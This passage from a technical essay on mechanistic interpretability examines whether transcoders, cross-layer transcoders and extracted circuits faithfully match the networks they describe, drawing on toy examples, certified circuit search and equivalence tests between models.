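A δ-equivalence check could detect this, but only with a tight tolerance. Within a radius ε of p, the feature's largest error is 2ε, so a check that allows δ = 0.1 on a region of radius 0.01 would accept it. In general, if two networks differ by at most δ throughout a region of radius ε, their average responses to a change in one coordinate across the region can differ by at most δ/ε per unit of change. The bound therefore restricts the mechanism only if δ is small compared with ε. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 6, the median bound that Ladner and Althoff certified on their smallest boxes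 is about 1,100 times the radius, which allows the SAE's average response to differ by up to about 1,100 from the response of 1 that it is supposed to reproduce.

Olah's proposed remedy is to train on the responses directly. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

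‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing the full tables would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random directions gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature, although some of the other features remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah doesn't recommend aiming for a perfect match. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If a feature uses ten neurons, activating it also slightly activates the other features those neurons represent, and a readable account should leave out this side effect. A transcoder could also get a misleading match by learning barely active features with steep slopes. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims. He also points out that a transcoder can stray only so far from the original mechanism,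 because it has to predict the right output after every layer with only one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

Real transcoders match poorly on this measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, which is low even if a perfect score is the wrong target. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining features on their own reached about 0.05.

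In pairs of transcoders trained identically except for their random starting weights, only about 22,000 of a million features in one transcoder had a close match in the other. The unmatched features aren't necessarily wrong, because several sets of features could describe the same computation equally well. But a researcher who bases an explanation on an unmatched feature might not find that feature again after retraining.

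The features that copy neurons did much better. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A single transcoder can therefore represent part of a layer's mechanism correctly and the rest incorrectly.

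### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to stray, because a feature that reads from layer 1 can write directly to layer 2 and beyond. Consider a small network whose inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 (true) or −1 (false). It determines whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true, in two steps:

- Layer 1 computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1).
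- Layer 2 computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the same holds for the other pair. Layer 2 therefore outputs 1 only if the values differ within each pair.

A cross-layer transcoder can get the same result in one step. It needs four features that read the original inputs, one for each combination with the answer "true". The feature for "a and c true, b and d false" is

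ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

The sum of the four features equals the output of layer 2 on all 16 inputs, and also for all real values of a, b, c and d between −1 and 1, so a sound verifier could certify δ = 0 on that region. Yet the resulting graph would show no connection from layer 1's results to the answer. Someone who relied on the graph would expect the network to still work after e, f, g and h were deleted, but the answer would then always be "false".

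Researchers who built this network by hand in early 2026 found that a trained cross-layer transcoder takes such a shortcut. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any layer 2 features, while ordinary transcoders recovered both steps. The cause is the penalty on active features, which increases little or not at all when an active feature writes to more layers. Some versions of the penalty measure the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers then adds √9 = 3 to the penalty, whereas nine separate features would add 9.

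The same freedom gives Ameisen and colleagues their shorter explanations. This is harmless if the original model's layers only pass a signal along, but not if a later layer computes something new from it.

The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer had over three times as many active features as later layers, and ordinary transcoders trained the same way showed no such imbalance. This fits the theory, but the ordinary transcoders could instead be representing steps that the model doesn't perform. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that write more to later layers tend to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 in two models. They regard this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections misrepresent the computation. The result is hard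 to interpret, though, because a feature that several layers actually compute together would not resemble any single neuron either.

Possible remedies include applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, limiting how many layers it can reach, and rewarding features that track real neurons. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, separate penalties made little difference to how features were distributed across layers.

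Skipping the step makes the shortcut give wrong predictions on other inputs. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0. But a skipped step can matter even when it causes no wrong predictions. The two adding programs would still work differently if the table had an entry for every number anyone will ever use, and the difference would matter to anyone who edits them.

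A checker can expose the shortcut without leaving the normal range of inputs by letting the results of layer 1 vary independently of a, b, c and d. No real input produces such combinations. They make error bounds for paraphrases less relevant, but they are useful here because they show which values a layer depends on.

### Axioms for checking each step

If agreement on the final answer is too weak, an obvious next requirement is that the intermediate steps agree too. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) turns this requirement into four axioms. They draw on *abstract interpretation*, a way of analysing programs by tracking a simplified version of each value, such as only the sign of a number.

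An interpretation here is a readable program with the same number of steps as the network. Since it works with symbols and the network with vectors, each step needs two translations. The abstraction α turns the network's activations into symbols, and the concretization γ turns symbols back into typical activations. The axioms compare the two programs in four ways:

| Axiom | What the interpretation computes | What must agree |
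|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | All steps up to i | The symbols after step i |
| Component equivalence | Only step i, starting from the network's own state | The symbols after step i |
| Prefix replaceability | All steps up to i, after which the network takes over | The final output |
| Component replaceability | Only step i, with the network doing the rest | The final output |

α plays the same role as the simulation relation in a compiler proof. But each axiom allows a certain error rate, which the paper calls ε, instead of requiring agreement on every input. Researchers estimate ε from random test inputs. The figures below are upper limits with 95% confidence, so the usual conditions for sampling apply.

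Common measures for transcoders fit into this table. Reconstruction error corresponds to component equivalence because each transcoder receives the original model's activations. Top-token agreement for a complete replacement model compares its outputs with the original's after all the steps have run in sequence.

### A better match outside, a worse one inside

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT, a logic puzzle. The input is a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and the model predicts whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every bracket is true. Each formula has ten brackets and five variables, so there are only 32 possible settings. The model is right 99.76% of the time.

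In this interpretation, the first layer parses the formula's clauses and the second layer tests truth assignments. Of the second layer's 512 MLP neurons, 34 matter. Each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is satisfied by any choice on that neuron's list. The other version uses small decision trees, which can also express conditions like "satisfied by this choice but not by that one". The error rates were as follows:

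| Disagreement with the network | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists predict the answer better but predict the neurons much worse, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would have chosen the less accurate account of the mechanism.

Another detail shows up only because the axioms replace parts of the network. The team counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but had to use 2 when converting "active" back into a number for the network. With the lower value, the final answer changed for 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists. This is probably because the real network adds up moderate activity from several neurons, while the interpretation treats any single active neuron as decisive.

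The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate. If each step has an error rate of 1%, the total is only guaranteed to stay within 10% after ten steps, and after 100 steps there is no guarantee. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the brackets in the first step's output with random ones. The error rates in the component checks on later steps didn't change, since those checks start from the network's own state. The error rate in the prefix check on the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%. Later steps can also remove errors. The decision trees often get some neuron wrong, but the answer is usually still right because it only depends on whether at least one neuron is active.

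### How a translation can hide a mismatch

Whether an interpretation satisfies the axioms depends heavily on the choice of the translations α and γ. Suppose a network stores 1/x and the interpretation claims that it stores x. With α(z) = 1/z, the two agree perfectly, because α itself computes the reciprocal. Palumbo and colleagues point out that restricting the translations, for example to linear functions, would expose the difference. A transcoder avoids this problem at layer outputs because its outputs are already in the network's own coordinates, but the problem returns when someone attaches descriptions to the features.

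The result depends just as much on how "agree" is defined. The study also tested a published interpretation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It found no mismatches when it treated two internal states as equal if the later steps gave the same result for both. When it instead compared the internal values rounded to one decimal place, every input was a mismatch. The interpretation captures what the rest of the network uses, but not the internal values themselves.

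### Circuits with a guarantee over a region

The axioms rely on sampled inputs, whereas Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a verifier to prove similar properties for circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit is part of the original network, so it has no separately trained weights that could compute something else. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the aim as finding the smallest circuit that explains a model's behaviour on a task.

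Researchers usually test circuits by ablation, and the results depend on which values they give the rest of the network. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and found that, under a more precise test, two reproduce the model's behaviour much less well than reported.

Hadad and colleagues therefore define two guarantees. A circuit is *input-robust* if its output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in a region, with the other components fixed at chosen values. It is *patching-robust* if its output on a given input stays within δ of the full network's when the other components take any values they could have on inputs in the region. The second guarantee covers changes that would reveal a hidden dependence on those components.

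To check the first, they combine the circuit and the full network, much as in a difference network, and run α,β-CROWN on the result. For the second, they give the two networks separate inputs, and the full network supplies the values for components outside the circuit. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove that the result stays within δ.

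They compared this with an ordinary search that tests each removal on samples, using small image classifiers and a network that processes images for aircraft taxiing. These are the results for input robustness, averaged over 100 runs:

| Dataset | Robust circuits, sampled search | Robust circuits, certified search | Time per circuit, sampled and certified | Components, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
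| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s and 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s and 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s and 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s and 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

The 100% is true by construction, because the search accepts a removal only with a proof. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits fail and how few extra components are needed to fix them. For CIFAR-10, the certified circuits are about 16% larger than the sampled ones and take about 13,000 times longer to find, at 50 minutes each.

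The results for patching robustness were similar. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of circuits found by setting the other components to zero were robust, as were 33.3% of those found by setting them to averages. The certified search again reached 100%, with circuits of almost the same size, and took about 90 minutes per circuit.

All of these networks are small enough for current verifiers. The search needs at least one verification query per component, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that such queries are not yet feasible for state-of-the-art models.

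### Two different circuits for one network

Even exact agreement on every input may not single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to compare definitions of "smallest", and it also illustrates this point. The network combines six components with XOR, written ⊕, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first component gives this result on its own by copying x₂. The second and fourth together also give it by recovering x₂ from x₁ ⊕ x₂, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits are both exactly right, yet they have no component in common.

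Patching doesn't distinguish the two circuits either if all the remaining components take their values from the same alternative input, because those values still cancel. In the strictest test, where each of these components can vary independently, both small circuits fail. The only circuits that pass contain all of the first five components, which make up almost the whole network.

### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

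Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, they can test whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works.

One method creates variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task. It then measures how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's. If, by this measure, network A is no closer to its own variants than to network B, and the same holds the other way round, the two probably share a mechanism. The method's score is near 1 if it can't distinguish the networks and near 0 if it always can.

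To test this on a known case, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They converted the algorithms into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged only 0.01. The method therefore detects differences that the outputs barely show and indicates how large they are.

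They also applied it to language models completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

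A similar test could compare a replacement model with its original, but it would provide statistical evidence, not a proof. The test also requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, so it depends on an earlier circuit analysis being right.

The theory behind the method shows that whether two mechanisms are the same depends on the level of detail used to describe them. If an interpretation treats the whole network as one step, any two networks with equal outputs share it. If it includes every weight, a network is equivalent only to itself. Whoever compares two networks has to choose a level of detail between these extremes.

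### Is equivalence the right standard?

That choice is central to a disagreement about whether replacement models should have to be equivalent to their originals at all. One side thinks this requirement conflicts with the purpose of explanations, because a description of a network that left nothing out would be as hard to follow as the network. The strict version of the XOR test has this effect, and so might a transcoder that matched every detail of an MLP layer's Jacobian. The simple lists for the 2-SAT model are wrong about some neuron in almost a third of cases, but a reader can quickly see from them how the model works. Developers who had to satisfy a verifier might produce replacements that are accurate but unreadable.

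The other side accepts that explanations omit things, but objects that nobody knows how much. In one well-known line of work, researchers built circuits from SAE features. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the circuits they actually interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21 to the model's outputs, on a scale where 1 would mean that the circuit accounts for the whole behaviour. That may be enough to learn something useful, but readers can judge it only because someone compared the circuit with the full model. An equivalence check with a tolerance also allows omissions, but it limits their combined effect and requires the developer to state the limit.

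Sceptics can reply that an average over samples also measures omissions, with a tiny fraction of the computation, and that a proof about outputs wouldn't settle whether the mechanism is the same. The one-step shortcut, for example, would pass with δ = 0. They would rather test an explanation by experiment. If the explanation is that certain neurons do addition, they would remove those neurons from the original network and see whether addition fails. This gives direct evidence about the original network and doesn't require an equivalent replacement model.

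For claims about what a component does, that reply seems largely right. But an experiment on a known component can't show that nothing else is involved. Safety reviewers will often want to make claims such as "this model has no circuit for X" or "nothing outside this graph affects the answer", which are about everything the explanation leaves out. Averages are weak support for these claims because the omitted part may matter only on rare inputs. More than half of the CIFAR-10 circuits that passed a sampled test failed somewhere in the surrounding region.

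The evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who claims that 28 neurons carry out addition can rely mainly on experiments with those neurons, but showing that a circuit is absent requires a limit on what the replacement model could have missed. That limit also has to hold when intermediate values change independently of the input, because otherwise the replacement may have skipped the step in question.
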